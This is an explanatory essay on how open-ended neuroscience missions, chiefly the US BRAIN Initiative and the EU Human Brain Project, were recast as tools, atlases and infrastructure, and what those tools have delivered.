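# Recasting open-ended science missions as tool and infrastructure building

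## What does it mean to give an open-ended research goal a deliverable?

Some research programmes pursue a goal that has no natural stopping point, such as understanding how the human brain produces thought. Nobody has said what a finished understanding would look like, so nobody can say how far off it is. A government that pays for such a programme still wants to know, after five or ten years, what it got. One response is to keep the broad goal as the reason for the work and promise something narrower that a team can finish, such as a better microscope, an atlas of brain regions or a shared computing service. Two large brain programmes that began in 2013 did this, the American one during planning and the European one after a public crisis.

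A programme's *mission* is the broad goal that justifies it; for both brain programmes, it was to understand how the brain works. An *endpoint* is an outcome, agreed in advance, that would show the mission is complete. The Apollo programme's endpoint was to land a crew on the Moon and return them safely. A *deliverable* is a specified product that a programme can finish and a reviewer can check, such as the atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain produced by the Allen Institute for Brain Science, a US nonprofit.

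A *tool* is anything that other people use to do research, such as an instrument, a method, a reagent, a dataset or a piece of software. One example is optogenetics, in which researchers put light-sensitive channels into chosen nerve cells and then shine light on those cells to make them fire. *Research infrastructure* is a lasting shared facility or service, physical or digital, with users, staff and running costs. An example is EBRAINS, the digital platform of brain data, atlases, models and computing services that the European programme left behind. Infrastructure is an awkward deliverable because it still needs funding after the project that built it ends.

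*Reframing* means promising tools or infrastructure instead of, or alongside, the open-ended mission. It relies on a *bridging assumption*, the claim that having the deliverable will advance the mission. Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz (2018), three officials of the US National Institutes of Health, stated theirs openly in *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*. They wrote that new tools have driven scientific revolutions throughout history, and that working out how the brain processes information requires such a revolution. Even if they are right about the history, their claim about the brain may be wrong.

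### The two brain programmes

President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) on 2 April 2013 and said he would ask Congress for $100 million for 2014. The public funders were the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research agency), the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The initiative promised tools that would let researchers monitor millions or even billions of individual neurons (nerve cells) as they interact to form thoughts or memories, according to WNCW's *Obama's Plan To Explore The Brain* (2013). NIH's share of the initiative reached $680 million in fiscal 2023 and fell to $321 million in 2025, according to NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) put the 2026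 figure at $429 million, of which $195 million came from a ten-year funding stream that ended with the 2026 fiscal year.

The European Commission launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013 as one of its first two Flagships, which are very large, long-term research programmes. It ran until 2023. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had been trying since 2005 to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer, and that became the project's aim too. According to Tim Requarth's *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (Nautilus, 2015), Markram said that scientists would be able to run drug trials on the simulated brain. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) gives the project's EU funding as €607 million, but the project's brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*,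 includes partners' contributions in that total. Redian News puts the EU's part at €406 million, compared with an original promise of €1 billion from all sources.

### The genome comparison

*Big data, open science and the brain* (2014) observed that commentators repeatedly compared both programmes with the Human Genome Project. That project set out in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA, which is about three billion base pairs (the paired chemical letters of the genetic code) long. Its planners knew the rough length of the sequence before they began, but they were badly wrong about other things, including the number of genes. The founding plan, DOE and NIH's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), estimated that there were 100,000 human genes, while a later statement of the project's goals gives 20,000 to 25,000. The error did not change the project's endpoint, because the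 sequence is the same length however many genes it contains.

Congress heard at the outset that the Human Genome Project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by 2005. It ended in April 2003 and under budget, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. The finished sequence covers about 99 percent of the gene-containing regions, at an accuracy of 99.99 percent. This endpoint was partly a convention, since somebody had to decide which regions counted and how many errors were tolerable, but a sceptic could check it against the project's published table of each goal, the standard achieved and the date.

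The American brain programme had no deliverable when Obama announced it. John Markoff and James Gorman pointed out in the *New York Times* that it had, as yet, no clearly defined goals or endpoint. The brain-injury researcher Donald Stein quoted them with approval in *Obama's Brain Map Initiative Needs a Rethinking* (2013), and wrote that without specific goals, hypotheses or endpoints, the research becomes a fishing expedition. He asked whether it would simply go on forever, and how anyone would know when they had the answers.

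On the day of the announcement, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, who had led the genome project to completion, told National Public Radio that the new initiative was a bit different because it would not be clear when the job was done. The next morning, in The Diane Rehm Show's *Mapping the Human Brain* (2013), he spoke of at least a decade of work to build a foundation for understanding the brain in health and disease. The initiative had a first-year budget, but nobody had yet worked out the cost of later years or defined success. A panel of neuroscientists was to set the milestones by the following summer.

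Scientists disagreed about whether a brain project could have had an endpoint like the genome's. Collins thought that a reference version of the brain's wiring might serve, as the reference genome had, with the differences between individuals left for later. Partha Mitra, a theoretical biologist, argued in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Weigh In on Obama's BRAIN Initiative* that the closest analogue of the genome was a map of how neurons connect, not the map of their activity that the initiative's early advocates wanted. A neuroscientist who blogs as Scicurious thought the wiring map was hopeless too. In Scientific American's *The BRAIN Initiative* (2013), Scicurious pointed out that connections differ from person to person and keep changing with stress, with the languages someone learns, and even with whether they ate breakfast. That objection is strongest against a standard map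 of every human connection, and leaves room for coarser maps or maps of smaller brains.

### Engineering and settled theory

Requarth made the complaint more general, arguing in Nautilus that the famous successes of "big science" were really engineering. Building a particle accelerator is enormously complicated but needs no new physics, though physicists may later use the machine to discover some. Reading the genome took clever methods and long hours in the lab, but no new molecular biology. The Moon landing required new rockets, navigation and life support, but the physics was already known. Requarth concluded from these cases that a field is ready for "big engineering" once it has a well-established theoretical structure.

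By that rule neuroscience was not ready, and the European simulation showed why. Anyone who simulates a brain has to choose a level of detail, such as atoms, molecules, cells or networks. Weather forecasters face a similar choice, but they can ignore individual atoms because fluid mechanics and thermodynamics connect the motion of molecules to pressure and temperature. Neuroscientists had no such theory. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute told Requarth that the field lacked a complete model even of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers had finished the worm's wiring diagram in 1986.

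This argument is strong against a giant simulation but much weaker against tools, and Requarth did not press it there. Although critical of both programmes, Requarth called new tools hugely important, reasoning that the better researchers can observe the brain, the better they can understand it. This is the same bridging assumption.

The distinction between science and engineering also helps explain why reframing appeals to planners. Recording from hundreds of thousands of neurons at once is a hard problem in nanotechnology and optics, but a team can work on it without a theory of thought. The lack of a theory becomes a problem again when somebody has to decide what the device should record. Stein wanted researchers to settle what needs measuring before they chose the technology, and borrowed a question from Mitra about how scientists would explain behaviour even if they had the electrical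 impulses of every neuron in a mammal's brain. Scicurious argued that sequencing became fast partly because the genome project gave engineers a concrete target, and that it was unclear how the BRAIN Initiative would get the technologies it wanted without one.

### From a working tool to an answer

Every reframing depends on three steps. A team builds the tool, other researchers adopt it (meaning that people who had no part in building it use it regularly), and their use of it answers the mission's question. Even an excellent tool does little for the mission if nobody else uses it, or if it is widely used but measures the wrong thing.

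Reviewers can check a new tool almost as soon as it is built, for example by testing whether a probe records from as many neurons as its specification requires. Adoption takes longer, but its timing can be roughly estimated. Scicurious allowed two years to get a new technique ready for publication, six months to publish it, about two years for other laboratories to gather preliminary data and win funding, and two more for their own experiments. The total is about six and a half years, well over half of a ten-year programme. This is one blogger's estimate, and Scicurious acknowledged that some techniques spread faster.

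The answer to the research question has no timetable. Nearly thirty years after the worm's wiring diagram, Koch remarked that nobody had a complete model of the worm. The genome project is a milder case. Its planners also had a bridging assumption, that the sequence would be the source book for biomedical science in the twenty-first century and of immense benefit to medicine. Ten years after the sequence was complete, Stein cited reporting by Gina Kolata of the *New York Times* on patients with rare disorders who had their genomes sequenced. Doctors found a genetic aberration in about a quarter of cases, and only about 1 percent of patients got a treatment and a major benefit from it. Stein was arguing against the brain initiative and ten years is early, so the figures are weak evidence against the planners' assumption. They do show that a programme can fully reach its endpoint without settling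 whether its larger promise will be met.

Official evaluations show the same unevenness. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the Human Brain Project for the European Commission the year after it closed, reported that the project had set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. It did best on the indicators that count institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it. For understanding, their summary gives no figure, only the judgement that the results made an important and influential contribution. Nobody knows what figure to ask for, so it would be unfair to blame the panel. But managers who have to show results will be tempted to base their decisions on the counts they have.

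### Reframing before the start and in mid-course

What reviewers can hold a programme to depends partly on when it reframes its goal. The BRAIN Initiative did so at the planning stage. Its name already promised neurotechnologies, and the panel that Collins appointed spent 14 months on a plan. In *The BRAIN Initiative* (2015), the panel's members recount how NIH turned their preliminary findings of September 2013 into calls for proposals to develop tools, which led to $46 million of awards. Nearly all of the money therefore came after the decision to build tools, so reviewers can compare the spending with a plan that preceded it.

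The Human Brain Project's leaders changed how they presented it partway through, after nearly 800 neuroscientists had signed a letter of protest in July 2014. They described the simulation as a tool for organising the world's brain data, and said critics had misunderstood that the project had always been about technology as well as science. Requarth found this hard to reconcile with the publicity that had sold the idea. The leaders' claim does have some support, though. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, describes the project's centrepiece as an effort to build data infrastructure and expand Markram's simulation, so the infrastructure was not purely an afterthought. By 2024, Pipa and colleagues gave the project's specific objective as a digital infrastructure that helps neuroscientists collect, share and model data. A reviewer of a programme with this history must choose whether to judge it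 by its original promise or its later one, and the Human Brain Project was far better placed to keep the later one.

Reframing the mission early avoids that confusion but does not remove the mission. The American panel wrote in NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014) that the focus was "not on technology per se", and it still named a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function as the initiative's most important outcome.

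## How did the BRAIN Initiative turn understanding the brain into a list of tools?

The BRAIN Initiative grew out of the Brain Activity Map, a proposal to record every electrical pulse from every neuron in a brain circuit. That aim was more definite than understanding the brain, and it came close to an endpoint, since a sceptic could at least ask whether a recording had left any neurons out. The panel that planned the initiative for NIH dropped complete recording as a general goal but kept most of the instruments it would have required.

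### Every spike from every neuron

In 2011, 13 neuroscientists and 14 nanoscientists met outside London and discussed the prospect of mapping a brain as it works, according to Columbia University's *BAM-BRAIN*. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that can last less than a thousandth of a second. In *Neural Circuit Mapping Project*, Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues (2012) proposed to record every spike from every neuron in a neural circuit, a group of connected nerve cells that together carry out a function. They would then infer the circuit's wiring from the recording. Their ultimate goal was to record all the activity of every neuron in the brain at once.

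The same five scientists and Miyoung Chun of the Kavli Foundation made the case publicly in *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*, published in *Neuron* in 2012. They argued that a circuit's function emerges from the coordinated activity of large numbers of neurons, and that capturing it required a full record of activity across complete circuits.

By the following March the emphasis had shifted, and Alivisatos and colleagues (2013), now a group of eleven, described the project in Science as "essentially a technology-building research program". The first two goals were to build tools to record most or all of the neurons in a circuit and tools to control each of those neurons individually. The third was to understand what the circuit does, for which the group listed methods for storing, sharing and analysing data and for modelling circuits. The group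 said researchers should be able to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many by year 10, and to observe a million by year 15. A million neurons would cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex.

The shift to tools therefore began with the project's own advocates, not NIH. They made it a few weeks before Obama's announcement, although they still wanted the tools in order to make complete recordings.

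### Mitra's objections

Partha Mitra, the theoretical biologist who thought a wiring map was the better analogue of the genome, replied to the 2012 version of the proposal in Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*. He left open whether the technology would work, because he thought technology was hard to predict, and asked whether a complete recording would mean anything if researchers had one.

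A brain's spikes depend partly on its own wiring and partly on what is happening to the animal. To make sense of every spike, researchers would also have to record every stimulus and everything the animal did. Because each animal is different and has its own history, they would then need to repeat the complete recording in one animal after another, without end. They could avoid this by recording fewer neurons in controlled surroundings, but Mitra wrote that they would then be doing what neuroscientists do anyway, and the grand project would shrink to a "specialized technology development project". Mitra meant the phrase as a put-down, but it fairly describes much of what NIH went on to plan.

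Even a complete recording would only show what one brain happened to do. Mitra compared it to a tape of every English sentence that somebody has spoken, which a tape recorder can play back without knowing English. Scientists want the laws that govern brain activity under all possible circumstances. In Mitra's view, those laws are determined by the connections between neurons and the physiology of individual cells. Someone who knew both could in principle work out every spike in response to any stimulus, but the 2012 paper included no plan to study either.

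The tape recorder is a good image, but it proves a little less than Mitra wanted. A linguist can learn a lot of grammar from a large collection of sentences, and a neuroscientist can fit a model to one set of recordings and test it on another. Researchers learn more if they can also interfere with the system. Alivisatos and colleagues had recognised this when they made controlling neurons their second goal.

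Mitra's last objection was to the proposal's appeal to collective phenomena in physics, in which many particles do together what none does alone. Mitra answered that physicists discovered such phenomena, and built theories of them, by studying matter in bulk. Thermodynamics came before a detailed understanding of how molecules move. Physicists can derive the wave equation for sound from the conservation of mass and momentum without tracking individual molecules, because most of the microscopic detail makes no difference at the larger scale. The equivalent in neuroscience would be to start from behaviour, memory and attention, and from what a nervous system must do to keep an animal alive. By then, many laboratories had spent two decades recording from dozens to hundreds of neurons at once. Mitra saw no tremendous new insight from this work, and noted that correlations between pairs of neurons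 accounted for much of what the laboratories found.

This is the most serious objection, but it fits poorly with the one about wiring. If microscopic detail mostly doesn't matter, a full wiring diagram may be as unnecessary as a full recording, and if it does matter, the case for recording many neurons gets stronger. Mitra, who had begun a project to map the circuits of the mouse brain, did not resolve this, and acknowledged that ideally nobody would have to choose between mapping circuits and building better electrodes.

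### What the NIH panel did with the objections

Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford co-chaired NIH's 15-member working group. Three members (Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski) had signed the 2013 article in Science. None of the six people who wrote the Neuron paper was a member. In the summer of 2013 the group held four workshops with invited experts, on molecular methods, recording and anatomy, theory and data analysis, and human neuroscience. After publishing its preliminary report that September, it took comments at an open meeting of the Society for Neuroscience and consulted the presidents of clinical societies.

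NIH's *BRAIN 2025* answers some of these objections much better than others, whether or not the panel had Mitra in mind. The panel agreed almost entirely with Mitra about behaviour. It wrote that nothing in neuroscience makes sense except in the light of behaviour, preferred experiments on whole, behaving animals, and wanted tools that could record from an awake brain while researchers measured what the animal did. This falls far short of recording every stimulus, but that is necessary only for someone who insists on recording every spike.

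The panel also had a good answer to the tape recorder objection. It made wiring and cell types, which Mitra had found missing, separate priorities, and added another for theory. It then proposed testing whether a theory that links brain activity to behaviour can predict what happens when researchers alter activity in a particular circuit. Playing back a recording would not pass this test, because the prediction is about something the brain has not yet done.

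The panel left the argument from physics open. It conceded that whether a neuroscientist would even want the activity of every neuron was "a subject of debate", and gave the sea slug *Aplysia* as an example. In the 1980s, researchers using voltage-sensitive dyes saw more than 100 neurons become active when the animal withdrew its gill, but other experiments suggested that just a few of them could control how the reflex changed with experience. To find out what the other neurons add, the panel proposed complete or nearly complete recordings from a few small systems, which would test the 2012 proposal's assumption that complete recordings were necessary.

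The panel's wording was inconsistent, though. Its summary of the recording priority refers to "complete neural networks", and NIH uses the same phrase on its website. A year later, in *The BRAIN Initiative* (2015), the panel's members instead described networks that researchers sample densely, and completely only in some test cases. The difficulty remains. Returning to the activity map in 2021, Fairhall asked how to design such a survey to reach a conclusive understanding, and thought that this would ideally take several competing theories.

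### Seven priorities

To get from understanding the brain to a list of tools, the panel first chose to focus on circuits, which are made up of thousands or millions of neurons. Researchers could already study single cells in fine detail and scan whole brains coarsely, but they knew much less about the scale in between. The panel then concluded in *BRAIN 2025* that to understand a circuit, researchers must identify its cells, trace their connections, observe their activity during behaviour and change that activity to see what follows. They must also work out the algorithms the circuit uses to process information.

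Most items on that list are laboratory tasks that an engineer can help with. The first five priorities follow the list almost item by item. The panel added one priority for human research and one for putting everything together.

| Priority | What researchers need to do | What the panel asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovering diversity | Identify the cells | A census of cell types, and ways to reach each type in a living brain |
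| 2. Maps at multiple scales | Trace the connections | Faster, cheaper mapping, from single synapses to the whole brain |
| 3. The brain in action | Observe activity | Better electrodes, optical sensors, microscopes and scanners |
| 4. Demonstrating causality | Change activity | Tools that control chosen cells with light, drugs or electricity |
| 5. Identifying fundamental principles | Find the algorithms | Theory, models and methods of data analysis |
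| 6. Advancing human neuroscience | Study people | Safer and more capable devices, and research networks built around consenting patients |
| 7. From BRAIN Initiative to the brain | Combine all of the above | A mechanistic understanding of mental function |

The panel also considered what a team could finish. It suggested the retina as a possible flagship for the census of cell types, because earlier progress made a retinal census the most likely to be completed within three to five years. Its goals for year 10 were a draft census of all major regions of the mouse brain and genetic access to at least 200 cell types. The census depended on a definition of a cell type that neuroscientists had not yet agreed on, so one of the first milestones was to agree on the criteria.

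### Keeping the tools and the mission together

The panel justified its emphasis on technology partly by pointing to the initiative's full name, in which the word "through" links the mission, brain research, to the deliverable, neurotechnologies. The word expresses the bridging assumption that developing the technologies will advance the research. The line in *BRAIN 2025* about technology "per se" also links tools to understanding, by putting the focus on the "development and use of tools" for gaining fundamental insight into the nervous system.

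The panel used calcium indicators to show what it takes to make a tool useful. In 1997 researchers published the first genetically encoded one, a protein that neurons can make themselves and whose fluorescence changes as they become active. GCaMP6, a far more useful version, came out in 2012 after about five years of concentrated work costing roughly $10 million. The basic method was the same, and the money had gone into making it work well enough for many kinds of experiment. The panel therefore wanted the initiative to pay for testing, refining and distributing tools as well as inventing them. It said the most potent indicator of a tool's value was its use outside the laboratory that developed it. For the long run it chose a harder measure, scientific and medical advances.

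Combining the goals of building tools and understanding the brain gives engineers a reason to work on questions that neuroscientists have. It also makes the initiative hard to criticize, because its defenders can point to the tools when critics say insight is missing, and to the insight that should follow when critics object to the focus on gadgets.

Under the heading "The Roads Not Taken", the panel explained what the initiative would leave to others. The initiative would concentrate on circuits and systems rather than spread small advances across every level from molecules to psychology. It also would not aim at particular diseases, which would stay with the NIH institutes that already worked on them. The panel argued that single-neuron recording, molecular neurobiology, brain imaging, human genetics and stem-cell research had each needed special support at the start, and that circuits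 now deserved the same.

NIH had asked the panel to consider diagnosing, treating and potentially curing brain disorders, but the panel did not make treatments the test of the programme. This was probably realistic for ten years of work on basic tools, though it meant the programme would not be judged by cures, which the public can recognise without help from neuroscientists. The panel still expected treatments to follow in the longer term, and gave the example of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which had grown out of knowledge of the brain's motor circuits.

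### Technology first, discovery second

The panel planned for the initiative to mainly develop and validate technology from fiscal 2016 to 2020, then mainly combine the new technologies to make discoveries from 2021 to 2025. It described this as a difference of emphasis. Scientific questions would guide the engineers from the start, and engineering would peak around year 5 but continue in the later years.

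Building the tools first is sensible because the research depends on them. But the panel expected the most serious scientific advances only after the technologies had been shown to work, so a reviewer who found little new understanding in 2020 would have learned almost nothing about whether the plan was working.

NIH put $40 million into the initiative in 2014 and planned $100 million for 2015. Its advisers recommended a rise to $400 million a year over 2016–20 and then about $500 million a year over 2021–25. They thought the full programme might come to around 5 percent of NIH's spending on brain research, and wanted the money to be additional to existing work. They preferred a gradual increase because talented scientists would be more willing to enter new collaborations if they saw a long-term commitment.

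The panel based these rough figures on the costs of comparable programmes, without a detailed cost analysis, and called them "extremely optimistic". The budget left out the cost of taking new recording or stimulating devices for humans through regulatory approval, which might be $100 million or $200 million per device. The panel hoped that companies and other funders would share that expense.

### From a picture of the brain in action to a million neurons

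Priority 3 shows how the panel turned a broad aim into a target with a date. The goal is to "produce a dynamic picture of the functioning brain" through better methods for monitoring neural activity on a large scale. As worded, this goal is hardly easier to check than understanding the brain, because it doesn't specify how dynamic the picture must be or how much of the brain it must show.

The panel then named four kinds of products: electrodes, optical sensors, instruments for optical recording, and better ways to monitor the human brain. It attached scientific questions to them, such as how the brain holds something in short-term memory and which circuit mechanisms underlie decisions.

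The panel then listed fifteen metrics for comparing recording methods. One is the number of neurons a method can record at once. In 2014, high-speed methods usually recorded tens to hundreds. Researchers had recorded up to 100,000 in transparent zebrafish larvae, but only at low speed. Other metrics cover how densely a method samples tissue, how fast it is, how much damage it does, whether it can follow the same cells over long periods, and whether the animal can perform behaviors of interest during recording. The panel warned that these metrics trade off against each other and that no single technology would be best on all of them. It expected many of them to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, and it based its milestones on that expectation.

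The milestones in *BRAIN 2025* carry numbers of a kind that an engineer could put in a specification. In years 1 to 5 the panel wanted:

- silicon electrode arrays with contacts 100 microns apart, four times the density of existing arrays, and reliable enough to become a standard laboratory method
- optical instruments, suitable for wide distribution, that record from 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in a behaving mammal
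- optical recording from five brain areas at once, in enough detail to distinguish single cells
- functional MRI, which tracks activity in the human brain from outside the skull, with a resolution of about 0.1 cubic millimetres.

For years 6 to 10, the optical target rises to between 1 million and 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal. A mouse brain has about 100 million neurons, so this would be 1 to 10 percent of a mouse's neurons. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

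The panel set an earlier deadline than the 2013 article. Alivisatos and colleagues had hoped to observe a million neurons by year 15, or about 2028, while the panel wanted instruments that could observe at least that many by 2025. The panel raised the count but no longer demanded that every neuron be observed.

The count is not based on an estimate of how many neurons a thought or a memory involves. The panel asked how researchers would know when they had recorded from enough neurons to understand a mental process, but had no answer. A team could therefore hit the target and still record too few neurons, or far more than it needed. As one short-term milestone, the panel wanted researchers to record every neuron in a transparent animal, such as a worm or a fly larva, during natural behaviour, and asked whether they could then understand the animal's full range of behaviours from the network's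 activity. If they could not, recording more neurons would not help, at least in that animal, because they would already have recorded them all.

The panel set no dates for some of its goals. It wanted a way to see individual cells across large parts of the human brain with little or no surgery, but wrote that this would require unknown mechanisms and that "no milestones or timelines are possible". It also expected to miss some of the dates it did set, and left future leaders to judge each project by its achievements and overall scientific momentum. The milestones are therefore tests of individual tools, but missing one would not by itself count as failure.

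### Priority 7 has no number

Priority 7 begins much like the others. In years 1 to 5, the panel wanted researchers to combine two or more tools, for example by recording from many neurons in an animal and then tracing the wiring of the same cells. This would let them test an idea about short-term memory: that the brain keeps track of where the eyes are pointing using neurons whose connections loop back and sustain their own activity.

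The milestone that concerns the mission is to apply the new methods to "fundamental questions about the healthy brain and brain disorders" in years 1 to 10, the whole length of the programme. Unlike the target of 1 million to 10 million neurons, it has no quantity or threshold, and any competent experiment in the field would contribute to it. The panel gave examples from five broad subjects: perception, emotion and motivation, cognition, learning and memory, and action. Under action, it asked how the brain manages to pick up a coffee cup, which involves dozens of muscles and regions from the cortex to the spinal cord. A full answer to that question alone could occupy many laboratories for more than a decade.

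The panel could have been more specific. The idea about eye position shows that neuroscientists had hypotheses precise enough to test, and a list of twenty such hypotheses, each with a date for settling it, would have given reviewers a standard for judging the second phase. *The BRAIN Initiative* (2015) explains why the panel wasn't more specific. The panel expected discoveries to come from small groups in hundreds of laboratories, not from a central committee, so it named problems and promising approaches and left the answers to the researchers. It also expected parts of its plan to be out of date within several years, and a fixed list of hypotheses might have aged faster than the targets for electrodes. These are good reasons to run research this way, but they leave "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding" without a definition that anyone could use to decide when it has been achieved.

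## What have the BRAIN Initiative's tools delivered?

The main ten years of the 2014 plan ended with fiscal 2025. By then researchers had three good tools: a census of cell types for the whole mouse brain, a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and thin probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once. NIH's BRAIN money paid for most of the census, a smaller share of the map and very little of the first probes, so not all of this progress can be credited to the programme. It is harder to find evidence that discovery took over from tool-building in the plan's second half, as intended.

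### A census of brain cells

To sort brain cells into types, researchers separate the tissue into single cells or nuclei and measure which genes are active in each one. Software then groups cells with similar patterns of gene activity, and imaging of thin slices shows where each group is located in the brain. NIH began funding this work on a large scale in 2017, through a network of more than 250 researchers, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap* (2025).

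The 2014 panel wanted a draft census of all major regions of the mouse brain by year 10. Hongkui Zeng's team at the Allen Institute published one on time, in *Nature* in December 2023. The team sequenced about four million cells and mapped the positions of roughly four million more in brain slices. It sorted the cells into four nested levels, with 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Any of these numbers could be used as the count of cell types. The team could therefore finish without settling what counts as a cell type, which makes the census complete by convention, much as the genome was.

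The panel's other target, genetic access to at least 200 cell types, is harder to assess. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025), the short version of the roadmap, lists tools for reaching defined cell types among the programme's achievements but does not give the number of cell types.

A first draft atlas of the human brain, based on more than three million nuclei, also appeared in 2023. By then, NIH had started a $500 million successor network to make reference atlases of mammalian brains. On 12 November 2026, the network published its atlas of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control movement, learning and decisions. Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases damage these structures. More than 50 institutions took part and all the data are open, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists create landmark cellular atlas*.

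The atlas describes 61 groups of cells that humans, macaques and marmosets share. *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia 'parts'* (The Transmitter, 2026) gives its size as 1.8 million nuclei, while *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关* (李, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, gives 25.5 million cells. The smaller figure is for the paper that defines the 61 groups, and the larger one apparently covers the whole collection. Of the 25.5 million cells, 21 million came from just six human brains.

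One of the new studies examined 1.1 million cells from 19 donors' striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia. The striatum has no clear anatomical borders, and its cells look alike under a microscope. By reading the cells' genes, the researchers found six sharply different zones that were similar from person to person. The differences between zones faded with age, especially in areas that Huntington's or Parkinson's disease affects. Another team studied nearly four million cells from 178 donors and found that the mix of cells varied between individuals, especially among glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. 李 noted that atlas-makers will have to allow for that variation and that six brains are too few to measure it.

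These discoveries, which older tools would have missed, are about what the striatum is made of. Finding out whether the six zones do different jobs would require recording from them, or interfering with them, in a behaving animal. Peter Strick of the University of Pittsburgh, who had no part in the work, welcomed the atlas as a parts list and told The Transmitter that "so much" would be built on it. He was predicting that researchers would use the atlas, which was all anyone could do on the day it was published.

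Other researchers have had time to use the earlier catalogues. In 2022 Stéphane Bugeon and colleagues at University College London filmed the activity of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, in the visual cortex of mice. They identified each cell's type from its gene activity, using a catalogue the Allen Institute had published in 2018. As a mouse became more or less alert, some types grew more active and others less, and a cell's position along a single axis of gene activity predicted whether its activity would rise or fall. The team had not built the catalogue, but needed it to make this finding about how the cells function.

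### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The wiring map came from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2016. IARPA wanted to work out the brain's algorithms and use them to improve machine learning. The programme cost about $100 million, mostly from IARPA and some from NIH's BRAIN Initiative.

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine showed film clips to an awake mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual areas. The neurons carried GCaMP6, the fluorescent indicator whose long refinement the 2014 panel had held up as a model. A team at the Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes, and a group at Princeton used machine learning to follow each cell from slice to slice. The reconstruction,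 which the consortium published in *Nature* in April 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. The software makes mistakes, and people have corrected them for only a small share of the neurons.

By comparing the activity and wiring of the same cells in the map, the consortium found that neurons that respond to similar features of an image are more likely to connect, even after accounting for how close their branches come to each other. Other laboratories had already seen this pattern between neighbouring cells in one layer of the cortex. The consortium showed that it also holds across layers and between visual areas, where earlier methods could hardly have tested it.

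MICrONS is the best answer so far to Partha Mitra's complaint about the missing wiring, but it also supports some of Mitra's other worries. All of its data come from one mouse, with one history, watching a particular set of video clips. Nobody can tell from a single animal how much of the wiring is typical.

Outside researchers can explore the data online, and BRAIN money has paid for a service that takes their requests to correct particular cells. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the mapped piece, and in May 2026 NIH called for applications to develop technology for wiring diagrams of entire brains (NIH 2026). MICrONS also achieved its deliverable far more clearly than its mission, since its best-known result is the map rather than the new machine-learning algorithms.

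### Probes that other funders paid for

The 2014 panel wanted silicon electrodes with contacts 100 microns apart to become a standard laboratory method within five years. The Neuropixels probe, which an international team described in *Nature* in 2017, has contacts about 20 microns apart. It has 960 of them on a shank roughly as wide as a human hair and records from 384 at a time. Hundreds of laboratories now use the probes, which the Belgian research centre imec manufactures.

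Neuropixels cost about $5.5 million to develop, around half as much as GCaMP6. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and the Wellcome Trust paid for it. The first two were private partners of the BRAIN Initiative when Obama announced it, so the initiative, broadly defined, deserves some credit. But Neuropixels is weak evidence for NIH's tool-building programme, because it suggests that a small group of funders with a clear specification would have produced good electrodes anyway.

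NIH did help pay for research that used the probes. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration also funded by Wellcome and the Simons Foundation, published recordings of more than 620,000 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a mouse turns a small wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern has appeared on. Signals about the pattern began in the visual areas and reached a limited set of other regions, while activity related to the upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere.

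A neuroscientist recording from one region with a single electrode could not have learned this, and would have been tempted to conclude that the movement is planned there. The result corrects this habit in the field, but it does not explain how the mouse decides, because activity that accompanies a decision may not help cause it.

The panel's boldest target was for optical recording. In 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's group at Rockefeller University, with BRAIN funding, recorded about a million neurons in the cortex of awake mice. This met the target as written, at the bottom of the panel's range and four years early. But the microscope scanned the whole volume only about twice a second, far too slowly to catch single spikes. The spike-by-spike record that the Brain Activity Map proposed is still far away.

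### Did discovery take over?

In 2019, two years before the planned shift to discovery, a second working group under Catherine Dulac of Harvard and John Maunsell of the University of Chicago reviewed progress in *The BRAIN Initiative 2.0: From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures*. The report kept the seven priorities and suggested five large projects. Three would produce tools or reference data: ways to reach specific cell types, an atlas of human brain cells, and a wiring map of the mouse brain. The other two would address how to treat disorders by acting on circuits and how the brain stores memories at rest.

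NIH later created large programmes for the first three. By 2025, its staff had named all three in *Inventing the Future* and made the project on treatments a priority for the next decade. *Inventing the Future* does not mention the memory project, the only one of the five that began from a question about how the brain works. Individual laboratories still study memory with BRAIN grants, so the omission reflects what NIH can organise on a large scale more than what its researchers find interesting.

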